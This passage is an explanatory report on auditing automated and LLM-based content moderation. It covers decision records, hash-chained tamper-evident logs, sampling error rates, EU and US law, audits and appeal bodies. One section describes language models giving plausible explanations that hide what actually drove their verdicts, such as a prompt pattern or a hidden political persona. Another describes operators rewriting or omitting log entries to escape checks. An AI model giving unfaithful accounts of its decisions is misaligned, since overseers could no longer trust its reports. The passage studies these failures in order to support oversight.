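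Real records contain much less detail. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that 25 platforms had filed in the EU's public database. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. The sample is small and mostly from one day, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades. Still, it shows that making a field compulsory doesn't guarantee a useful answer. When first tested, Brandes's own record format also accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were blank.

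The platform also has to write the record when it makes the decision. American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and distrust reasons it gives later.

### Why an LLM's explanation doesn't prove how it decided

When a platform asks an LLM to explain a decision, the explanation may not match the computation that produced the decision, even though it often reads like a careful reviewer's reasoning. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this mismatch in earlier models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

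A moderation model with a political persona in its prompt, like those Civelli and colleagues tested, could likewise cite the hate-speech rule to justify every verdict, and only the stored prompt would reveal the persona.

An auditor can learn more by rerunning the system with one detail changed, such as the party named in otherwise identical posts. If the verdict changes, the party mattered, regardless of the written explanation. LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to run both versions many times. The test also requires the original model, which a platform may lose if it rents the model and the supplier retires that version.

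*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers of AI agents to log reasoning traces as well as inputs and outputs. The traces are worth keeping because any discussion of a user's political party in them would be strong evidence of a problem, although its absence would be much weaker evidence that there was none.

### Making later changes visible

A good record is of little use if the operator can rewrite it before an audit. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit.

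A tamper-evident log exposes such edits. It starts with a hash of each entry, the kind of code platforms use to find exact copies. A common method, SHA-256, turns an entry of any length into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to write a false entry with the same hash as the true one.

The log then chains the hashes together, so that each one also covers the one before:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

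Here *r*ᵢ is entry number *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. Anyone who edits entry 500 has to recalculate its hash and every later one, or the chain will no longer match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, also numbers its entries. Its checking tool recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break.

But an operator who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, and the new chain will pass the check. The operator can also delete the latest entries. The log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype privacy filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, still passes its own check without them.

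To prevent this, the platform has to give outsiders a commitment at regular intervals, such as the latest hash. Once they hold the hash from noon on Thursday, any change to an earlier entry will produce a hash that doesn't match theirs. If the platform publishes a commitment every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, works on this principle. The logs use a Merkle tree, which IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes as a tree in which each node above the bottom row is a hash of the nodes below it. The top hash, called the root, covers every entry. In a log of 189,000 suspensions, a user would need at most 18 other hashes to confirm that the published root covers their entry, and would not have to see anyone else's.

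An earlier draft of the standard, the IETF's *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, explains how anyone can verify that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. Outsiders can also detect a log that shows different people different versions, but only if several of them keep the roots and compare them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which presents a signed log for AI policy decisions, acknowledges that its log is only local evidence because it has no public service or outside witnesses. A platform that posted roots only on its own website would have a similar limitation.

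### Missing and false entries

Hashes protect an entry only after the platform writes it. If the software records a 40-second review that never took place, the hash chain will preserve the false entry. Brandes altered a sample record to change a disagreement between annotators into unanimous agreement. The altered record passed every automatic check, and a reader could not have spotted the change without another record to compare it with.

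Omissions are just as hard to detect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) that used 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by an AI agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. Zhao proves more generally that if an operator could leave out a violation without changing any record that someone else keeps, no check of the operator's own log can establish that there were no violations.

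*Mandato* (2026) describes a system for controlling AI agents and claims that auditors can verify that its log is complete without having to trust the operator. This can be true for actions that have to pass through the system's checkpoint, but not for actions that bypass it.

Under Certificate Transparency, major browsers reject a certificate that comes without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to its owner. Moderation lacks this advantage because a suspension silences the user whether or not it is logged.

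Zhao's remedy is a second record, written by someone the operator does not control. Users can provide one for suspensions. If each suspension notice included the number and hash of its log entry, an appeal body could collect notices and look for any that had no match in the log. But this wouldn't work when a platform demotes posts without notifying the user.

The platform's claims also have to be specific enough to test. According to Zhao's criteria, "A person approves every suspension" is too vague until the platform states which policy and dates the claim covers, which records would show whether it is true, and who writes those records. One suspension with no matching entry in a complete approval log would then disprove the claim. To prove it, the auditor would need evidence that the records cover every suspension and that each suspension had a valid approval.

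### Estimating errors from a sample

Auditors rarely have time to examine every case, but a random sample can show how often the system is wrong. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 of a platform's restrictions at random and finds that 60 were mistakes. The estimated error rate is 6%, and the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of restrictions, so 1,000 cases serve almost as well for ten million restrictions as for 100,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

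The platform must not choose which cases are audited. The auditor can wait until the platform has published the log's root, then pick entry numbers using a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw. If the platform changed an entry after that, the log would no longer match the published root.

Small groups need separate samples. Suppose 2% of restrictions concern posts in a minority language, and 20% of those are mistakes. A sample of 1,000 restrictions would include only about 20 in that language. If four were mistakes, the true rate for the language could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. A separate sample of 1,000 restrictions in that language would reduce the margin of error to about 2.5 percentage points. When combining the samples, the auditor has to weight each group by its real share of restrictions.

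A sample of restrictions also omits any manipulation the detector missed. The auditor has to sample unflagged accounts too, but in the election example, so few of these belong to the operation that a random sample of 1,000 has a 36% chance of containing none. If the auditor found none, as many as 29,000 of the 9.8 million unflagged accounts could still belong to the operation.

Auditors can find more missed accounts by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. If half of the 10,000 missed accounts were among the 100,000 ranked just below it, a sample of 1,000 from that band would contain about 50. But accounts that vary their wording and timing may rank much lower, so auditors also have to sample the remaining accounts, where their estimate of the number missed will be rough.

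Platforms often have appeal figures, but these give a biased estimate of the error rate because users decide whether to appeal. Suppose 6,000 of 100,000 restrictions are wrong. One in ten wrongly restricted users appeals, and 80% of those appeals succeed. One in a hundred rightly restricted users also appeals, and 10% of those appeals succeed. Reviewers then reverse 574 of the 1,540 decisions they hear. Those reversals are 37% of appeals and 0.6% of all restrictions, while the true error rate is 6%.

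PPC Land's *European Data Protection Board clarifies DSA compliance for marketers* reports that the European Commission cited a 35% success rate for appeals to restore content. That figure alone is compatible with either a very low or a very high error rate. Comparisons between groups can also mislead. If speakers of one language receive notices they can't read, fewer of them will appeal, and the system will seem to make fewer mistakes about them.

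### What secrecy protects

If a platform announced that it flags accounts that share the same link within five minutes of each other, an influence operation could avoid being flagged by waiting six minutes. This is the main argument for keeping signals and thresholds secret, though there is little direct evidence of how much disclosure helps manipulators. Chappidi and colleagues discuss a comparable case from office work, and suggest that records about such monitoring could help employees find ways around it. Some Amazon employees who had to tap a card to prove attendance left soon after tapping in, so the company defined a visit as at least two hours. Platforms can also change their measures when manipulators evade them.

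Keeping the rules secret also protects less than it seems to, because a well-funded operation can create accounts, vary their behaviour and see which ones the platform suspends. A party volunteer can't do that, so secrecy may hinder innocent users more than the operation.

Much of what an audit needs, including the rule itself, error rates for each group, and thresholds no longer in use, would give manipulators little help. A platform could publish each threshold a few months late, with the dates it applied. To let others check that it hasn't altered the threshold in the meantime, it could combine the threshold with a long random number, publish a hash of the two on the day the threshold takes effect, and reveal the number later. Without the random number, an outsider could find the threshold by hashing every value from 0.00 to 1.00.

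### What stored evidence exposes

The record of the volunteer's suspension contains their political posts and a list of 39 people who campaign with them. Together, the records for all 189,000 flags show who is politically active and with whom. A hacker could steal them, or a government could demand them.

EU law gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions. According to Skadden's *Platform Regulation and Privacy* (2025), a law firm's reading of draft guidelines on the DSA and data protection, platforms are barred from using such data for automated decisions, which may include the automated removal of illegal content. This makes it harder to test for political bias, because an auditor must know or guess users' politics to compare error rates between parties. Auditors can partly avoid the problem by setting up matched accounts for rival parties. The final version of the guidelines,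 *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) from the EU's board of data protection authorities (EDPB), recommends collecting as little personal data as possible.

Deleting too many records can make a system impossible to check. Chappidi and colleagues cite South Wales Police, whose face-recognition system deleted images of people it did not recognise, to protect their privacy. This hindered later attempts to assess whether the system was fair. A platform that deleted everything about the accounts it cleared could not later learn how many of them belonged to an influence operation.

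*aiAuthZ* encrypts the details of each log entry and erases them after a fixed period, but keeps the hashes and outcomes so that the hash chain can still be verified. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents working together, similarly recommends keeping sensitive content in a separate encrypted store, though it acknowledges that confidentiality is not fully solved. Once the details are erased, an auditor can confirm that the platform suspended the volunteer but can no longer check whether the suspension was justified.

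One compromise is to keep the full evidence until the appeal period ends, which in the EU is at least six months, and then delete all but a random sample. Keeping 5,000 of the 189,000 cases would remove 97% of the stored speech and still be enough to estimate the detector's precision to within 1.4 percentage points. Platforms could keep threshold changes, prompt versions and official requests for much longer than posts, because deliberate misuse can take years to emerge and these records are the most likely to reveal it. They contain little about users, and platforms could remove users' names from the requests.

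### Do tiers of access solve the problem?

The usual answer to both problems is to give different people different levels of access.

| Who | What they see | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Their own posts, the rule, the reason and the outcome of any appeal | Whether the platform treats others the same way |
| The public | Rules, error rates by group, past thresholds and log roots | Any individual decision |
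| Vetted researchers | Random samples of cases without names, on a secure system | Actions missing from the log |
| The regulator or its auditor | Live thresholds, the history of changes, official requests and full cases when needed | Actions missing from every record, including the users' |

Tiered access works fairly well for catching honest mistakes. The volunteer can explain the party branch after seeing the matching links, and researchers can measure error rates without knowing anyone's name. However, an operation with 40 suspended accounts would also receive 40 explanations. The platform could show each user the matching links but leave out the exact times and the other accounts, which would also protect the other users' privacy.

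Removing names doesn't make researchers' samples anonymous, because anyone can find the author of a public post by searching for its text. Researchers therefore have to work on a system they can't copy the data from.

The top tier of access is the most dangerous if the government is the source of misuse. In India, full access for the ministry that sends takedown notices would give it the names of protesters. The body with full access must be independent of the people who request removals, and it should need a court's permission to identify a user. The platform should also log each time someone opens a case, and outsiders should be able to check that log.

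Only parts of this arrangement exist. Under the DSA, the platform sends the user a full statement of reasons and submits a version without personal data to the public database. Brandes points out that the public version has no field explaining how to challenge the decision. X publishes the notes and ratings from Community Notes, which makes that system unusually easy to check.

Cryptography may eventually replace some of this access. A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider verify that a computation was correct without seeing the data or software behind it. A platform could publish a hash of its detector and later prove that this detector gave the volunteer a score of 0.93. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists methods for several kinds of model, including LLMs, but there seems to be no public example of a platform using one for moderation. Such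 a proof would expose a platform that secretly used a harsher detector on one party's supporters, but it would not show that the published detector was fair or that the evidence was genuine.

Research on moderating encrypted messages has faced the same problem for longer, because users want proof that the system looks only for what the company says it looks for. *SoK* (2023), a survey of that research, found that about half the works mentioned transparency, and that 30% of those gave no concrete way to achieve it. Many of the works that relied on secure hardware proposed having it certify which software it was running. In all but one of these proposals, only the company's server could check the certificate, so users would still have to trust the company.

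## What does the law require platforms to disclose, and when must a human decide?

The DSA requires platforms to disclose part of the record described above. It requires human supervision only once a user complains, and does not require a person to approve a restriction before it takes effect.

### One post under the DSA

Suppose the volunteer from the earlier example lives in an EU country. On the Thursday before the vote, the platform's detector flags a post of theirs that links to a candidate's leaflet, and the platform demotes it.

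Under Article 14, the platform's terms and conditions must already describe its moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. But the legal text, which the Council of the EU published in 2022, allows software to find a post, decide to demote it and do so without anyone looking at the post.

Article 17 then entitles the volunteer to a statement of reasons by the day the restriction starts. The article covers demotion as well as removal and suspension, so a platform may not secretly hide a post for breaking its rules. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the post and whether software took part in the decision.

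This is much less than an auditor would need. The statement doesn't have to include the detector's score, the threshold, the software version or how long a reviewer spent on the case. The volunteer would learn that a machine was involved, but not that a manager had lowered the threshold the day before.

Some restrictions need no statement of reasons. One exception covers "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mainly means spam. It shouldn't cover a political influence operation, even one run by bots, because the content isn't commercial, but a platform that classifies coordinated accounts as "spam" might claim the exception anyway. Article 17 also applies only when the platform restricts something as illegal or against its terms. It may therefore not cover a ranking system that gives less weight to accounts that post in unison without finding that they broke a rule, or a label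 that leaves a post's reach unchanged.

Article 20 gives the volunteer at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This leaves some doubt about how much the staff must do, because supervision could mean watching over a system that drafts the answers, which is closer to a human on the loop than in it. Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, reads the European Data Protection Board's 2025 draft guidelines as requiring meaningful human review of complaints.

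The article requires the platform to handle complaints in a timely manner and correct mistakes without undue delay, but it sets no deadline in hours or days. It also doesn't require the platform to restore the post in the meantime. A platform that reversed the demotion on Monday, after the Sunday vote, might well have complied. The volunteer can also turn to a court or an outside dispute body, but neither is likely to be faster.

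Article 23 offers some protection against organised abuse of the process. After a warning, platforms must temporarily stop processing reports and complaints from anyone who often submits manifestly unfounded ones. This could stop a group that files false reports to silence a critic, if the platform notices the pattern.

The public gets two further records. Article 24(5) requires the platform to send its statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's Transparency Database. Article 15 requires it to publish regular reports with totals, along with indicators of its automated tools' accuracy and error rates.

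### Can a user tell whether a government was behind it?

The DSA is stricter about government orders than the Indian system. An order to act against illegal content must name the authority that issued it, state its legal basis, and explain why the content is illegal. The platform must tell the user about the order and how to challenge it, and national regulators receive copies.

The public sees less, because Article 17 exempts government orders and the database has to contain only Article 17 statements. A platform can therefore leave every government-ordered restriction out of the database, and the public can then see only the totals by country and type of content in the platform's reports.

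Officials can also report a post through the same form as anyone else. The platform then decides whether to act, and it has to tell the post's author who reported it only "where strictly necessary". Public bodies, including police units, can become "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first. Trusted flaggers have to publish yearly accounts of their reports, but officials who use the ordinary form do not, so a government that wanted to hide its role would use the form rather than issue an order.

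### What the disclosures reveal

Two years after the DSA took full effect, platforms had reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' posts or accounts, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users are clearly using their right to complain, but the number of reversals doesn't measure how many wrong decisions went uncontested.

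The platforms' other disclosures are less reliable. By 2023, researchers had found that X described its moderation as purely manual in the database but acknowledged automated tools in its own reports, according to *Trading nuance for scale*. Other early studies found that platforms mostly cited their terms of service without saying which provision a post had broken and left most of the optional fields empty.

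The Commission tried to fix part of the problem by prescribing a common format for the reports. The first reports in this format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large platforms with the 630 million statements those platforms had sent to the database for the second half of 2025.

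Platforms differed widely in how much automation they declared. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. X still marked nearly all of its statements as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had restricted almost every post on the day it appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. Pinterest reported that software alone made most of its decisions but marked 99% of its statements as only partly automated.

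The numbers of restrictions in platforms' reports and in the database also differ. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content that breached its terms, but the database holds only 170,000 of them. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and filed 690,000, while X reported 20.9 million and filed none. Part of the gap could be legitimate, since the exception for commercial spam excludes some actions from the database, but Trujillo and colleagues say the two counts should in principle match. Facebook's counts roughly match, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database.

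Some errors should have been obvious. X labelled nearly all its entries as synthetic media, although it is largely a text platform. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The median delay between a decision and its filing was 31 days at X and 18 days at TikTok. With either delay, the decision on the volunteer's post would not enter the public record until well after the election.

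Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle the reports and the database entries. On their five-point scale, X's report shares the top score of 4.67 with Meta's two platforms, while its database entries get 1, the lowest possible. They also recommend that software check each report against the required format before publication. This would catch misplaced country codes and missing fields, but not a statement that wrongly describes an automated decision as manual.

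Their study checks a platform's claims against each other, not against what the platform did. Meta's two counts could agree because both are right or because both come from the same incomplete source. Users can't help much with checking, because the public entries don't identify the post or the account. The volunteer, for example, has no easy way to find their own case and see whether the platform described it truthfully.

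On 2 December 2026, the Commission discussed these problems with the largest platforms and national regulators. According to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, they covered the reports' format, the labels for different kinds of violation, the quality of the data and the inconsistencies between the two sets of disclosures. The participants promised to cooperate and to publish the most accurate data possible. The Commission's account mentions no deadline or penalty.

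### Why the error rates can't be compared

"Error rate" can mean several things. The operator of the detector in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 99,000 of its 189,000 accounts, could truthfully report any of these figures:

- 1%, the share of innocent accounts that it flagged;
- 1.1%, the share of all accounts that it classified wrongly;
- 4%, the share of suspensions that users got reversed, if a tenth of the innocent ones appealed and 80% of them won;
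- 52%, the share of flags that were wrong.

The common format reduces this confusion by asking for accuracy, precision and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. But even these depend on which items the platform tests. If *A* is accuracy, *P* precision and *r* recall, and all three come from the same test, then the share of rule-breaking items in that test must be

π = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *P*)/*P*].

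The numerator is the share of all items that the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of missed items plus false alarms, divided by the number of items that really broke a rule. The table applies the formula to the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected from the reports.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
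| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | None fits |

If the figures are right, YouTube tested its system on roughly ordinary traffic, while TikTok tested almost entirely on posts that broke the rules. Their precision figures can't be meaningfully compared, because precision falls when rule-breaking is rare. Pinterest's numbers imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless items in its test. If it flagged the same share of harmless items in traffic where one item in a hundred broke a rule, its precision would drop from 96% to about 8%. Its actual precision in such traffic would probably be higher, since ordinary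 posts are easier to clear than those in such a test.

Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall cannot all describe one set of decisions, because with that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 90%. The company may have averaged results from different countries or used a different test for each measure.

YouTube's recall figure of 0.15% is also odd, because it would mean that its software missed nearly every violation. When violations are rare, software can miss nearly all of them and still be 98.9% accurate. YouTube may have defined recall differently, but a reader can't tell from the number.

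The law also requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language, which could expose bias like that faced by Arabic speakers on Facebook. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Even full compliance would leave out Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which are not official EU languages. The overall figures also combine every kind of violation, so they don't show how well any platform detects influence operations.

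### When data protection law requires a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring human involvement before a decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, all with safeguards. If a platform relies on a contract or consent, the user can demand that a person intervene.

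The EU's board of data protection authorities suggested in its 2025 draft guidelines that automatically removing a post or suspending an account may count as such a decision, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR quo vadis*. In the final guidelines, adopted on 17 September 2026, the board added that a recommender system's choice of what to show someone may also count, particularly if the consequences for that person are serious. Most rankings will not have consequences that serious.

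Demotion can affect a user seriously enough to fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, at least according to one court. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher whose account X had made hard to find in searches. X's software had misclassified a post in which he criticised an EU proposal on child abuse material. The court found that X had broken these GDPR rules as well as the DSA's rules on notice. Mekić used his account professionally, which helped to show that the restriction affected him seriously. A casual user might find that harder to prove.

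The word "solely" weakens Article 22 because it gives platforms a reason to add a reviewer, however little the reviewer does, and to label decisions "partly automated". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a suspension might still fall under Article 22 if the reviewer nearly always follows the detector's score, although the court was not considering moderation.

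Article 22 also doesn't cover how a person sets the threshold. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that a decision under the article must concern an individual case, so general rules don't count. The volunteer could contest their own suspension but not the threshold change that caused it and thousands of others.

### Does the AI Act reach moderation?

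The EU's AI Act contains the logging and oversight duties that seem to fit best, but both apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically while they run. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them.

Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work, and content moderation isn't among them. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of the largest platforms, but the final law left them out. The Act therefore doesn't require logs or human oversight for an ordinary coordination detector.

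The annex includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A defensive agent that answers voters' questions with arguments against a candidate's claims would probably be covered. An agent that only corrects false polling times is a harder case, because its operator would deny intending to influence votes, though the correction may well affect who turns up.

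A detector meant to stop influence operations would normally fall outside, because classification depends heavily on a system's stated purpose, and the detector's is to protect the election. A government or owner who tuned a detector to bury the opposition would have built a system for influencing an election, but would be unlikely to describe it that way in the documentation. By the time an investigator discovered the misuse and could argue that the logging duty had applied all along, there might be no logs to examine.

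The timing weakens the Act further. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, so elections before then will take place without them. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Even once the duties apply, companies will generally have to keep the logs for only six months, which may be too short to uncover deliberate misuse.

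### The United States

The DSA requires platforms to give users an explanation, but a US law requiring the same explanation may violate platforms' freedom of speech.

Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could moderate and required them to explain individual removals. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, in July 2024, the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority made clear that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed under its own rules. It told the lower courts to ask whether the duty to explain removals burdens that expression too much. An American version of Article 17 might therefore survive, but a requirement to issue hundreds of millions of statements a year would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

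Automation could weaken the platforms' position. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what counts as hateful. The court did not answer this. If the answer is no, legislators would have more freedom to regulate a fully automated defence than one that carries out detailed human instructions.

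*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a 2022 California law that required reports from large platforms rather than individual explanations. Twice a year, platforms had to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and how they enforced those rules. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on contested political subjects. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce them. X, which brought the case, publishes one of the most complete reports under the DSA.

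A serious argument for the American position is that a state official who can demand to know how a platform defines disinformation can also press it to adopt a different definition. This risk is lower for a count of reversed suspensions, which doesn't require the platform to state a view on what is true, and a court might accept a duty to publish that count more readily than a duty to define extremism. The drawback of the current position is that most users in the United States have no general legal right to learn why a platform hid their post.

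Where no law applies, platforms can follow voluntary standards such as the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics published in 2018 and expanded in 2021. Under the principles, companies should publish figures on their moderation, notify users and offer appeals. In places the principles go further than the DSA. The original version called for appeals to be heard by someone who took no part in the first decision. Under the 2021 version, companies should also tell users when a state was involved in a restriction, which would include cases where an official reported the content through the ordinary form.

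Large companies including Facebook, Google and Twitter endorsed the principles in 2019, but nobody can penalise a company that ignores them. In a 2023 study, Urman and Makhortykh compared platforms' reports with the principles and found uneven disclosure, including about government requests, according to a summary by Trujillo and colleagues.

### Defences that escape these rules

The DSA regulates companies that carry or host other people's content, so it doesn't cover a government's own detector. If France's VIGINUM flags a network and a platform then suspends the network's accounts, the platform must give the account holders statements of reasons, but the DSA requires nothing of VIGINUM. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and this exemption may cover VIGINUM's detector. If it does, the main restraints on VIGINUM are the decree that governs it and its ethics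 committee.

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic also ban accounts they link to influence operations, and publish reports on selected cases. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service under the DSA. If it is, Article 17 would require the developer to give a banned user a statement of reasons. But only users of online platforms have the right to a complaint process supervised by staff, and a private chat doesn't qualify because it doesn't spread content to the public. A propaganda researcher who is banned by mistake might therefore have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only if software alone imposed the ban.

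Small platforms are exempt from the complaint and database rules, but they must still give their users statements of reasons. A tool that people install in their own browsers, like AI Watchdog, hosts nothing and restricts nobody else's speech, so few of the DSA's rules apply to it. If the tool's supplier changed which brands or arguments counted as manipulative, the DSA would not require it to tell the people who rely on the warnings.

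## What have outside auditors, appeal bodies and researchers found?

A platform's public reports can agree with each other and still be wrong, so somebody outside the company has to check them against what its systems did. In the EU, auditors, appeal bodies and researchers all do some of this checking. Auditors can look inside the platform, but the platform chooses and pays them. Appeal bodies are funded largely by the platforms and see only the disputes that users bring. Researchers choose their own questions and find their own funding, but usually have to work with what the platform makes public.

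### Audits that the platform pays for

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the law, which include following the rules on notices, complaints and transparency reports, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions.

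An auditor cannot audit a platform if it has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to report how it will make them or to justify refusing. The platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, though it can remove confidential passages.

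An auditor's positive opinion may be weak evidence that a detector is accurate. If an auditor picks 25 suspensions at random and finds that every user received a proper notice, the true share of faulty notices could still be as high as 11%. Even if every notice were perfect, the suspensions themselves could be wrong. To find out, the auditor would have to decide a sample of cases afresh, which takes much longer than checking that a procedure exists and that staff follow it.

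The first audits appeared in late 2024, and the 2026 audits are the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes two cases in which an auditor openly contradicted its client. AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low", but FTI Consulting found that the company had not shown that its safeguards against illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products were effective enough. FTI also rated Pornhub as non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to check every visitor's age. So auditors can criticise the companies that pay them, but Pornhub's refusal shows that a bad opinion doesn't force a platform to change.

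The 2026 audits also leave out some of the most important questions. KPMG declined to judge how well TikTok protects minors, meets its transparency obligations and lets users report illegal content, because regulators were already investigating those areas. For the same reason, Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of Shein, a Chinese online shop, including some about how Shein explains its recommender systems and lets users change them. The auditors argued that they could not see confidential information held by the regulators.

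That is a reasonable ground for withholding a legal verdict, but it means the audit gives no opinion where suspicion is strongest. Investigations are also slow. The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later, so a platform could go through two audit rounds without an opinion on the disputed matter. An auditor could still publish what it tested and found, and leave the verdict to the regulator. This would be especially useful for TikTok, because outsiders cannot check its claim that software alone made 91% of its restrictions.

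Comparing companies' risk assessments from year to year has also become harder. Meta merged its assessments for Facebook and Instagram into one report that is 45% shorter, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing, Shein and others also changed how they measure risk. If a company reports a lower election risk than the year before, readers may not be able to tell whether it improved its defences or changed how it measures the risk.

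TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos it missed, the total doesn't show how well the labelling works.

### Appeals to an independent body

Under Article 21 of the DSA, users who disagree with a platform's decision can take it to an out-of-court dispute body certified by a national regulator. People who reported a post that the platform left up can do so too. The service must be free or nearly free for users. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and normally can't recover its own costs from a user who loses.

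Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions. Nine of the bodies now work together in a network, according to Hughes (2026) in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, and was the founding director of Meta's Oversight Board. The trust that funds the Oversight Board also gave the Centre its start-up grant.

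Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) reports more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The Centre made about 10,300 decisions. It reviewed the disputed content in only 2,907 cases, and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59%. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default.

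A default ruling shows that the platform did not cooperate, but not that its decision was wrong. Counting default rulings together with rulings made on review would give an "overturn rate" of 88%. The Centre's first report, which covered the ten months to August 2025, combined them in its main finding. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* gives that finding as "more than three-quarters" of decisions going against the platforms, either on review or because they sent no content. The newer report separates the two, and the results differ greatly by type of dispute.

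| What the user disputed | Decisions after reviewing content | Share overturned on review | Share decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About two-thirds |
| The platform left a post up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About one-third |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Nearly all |

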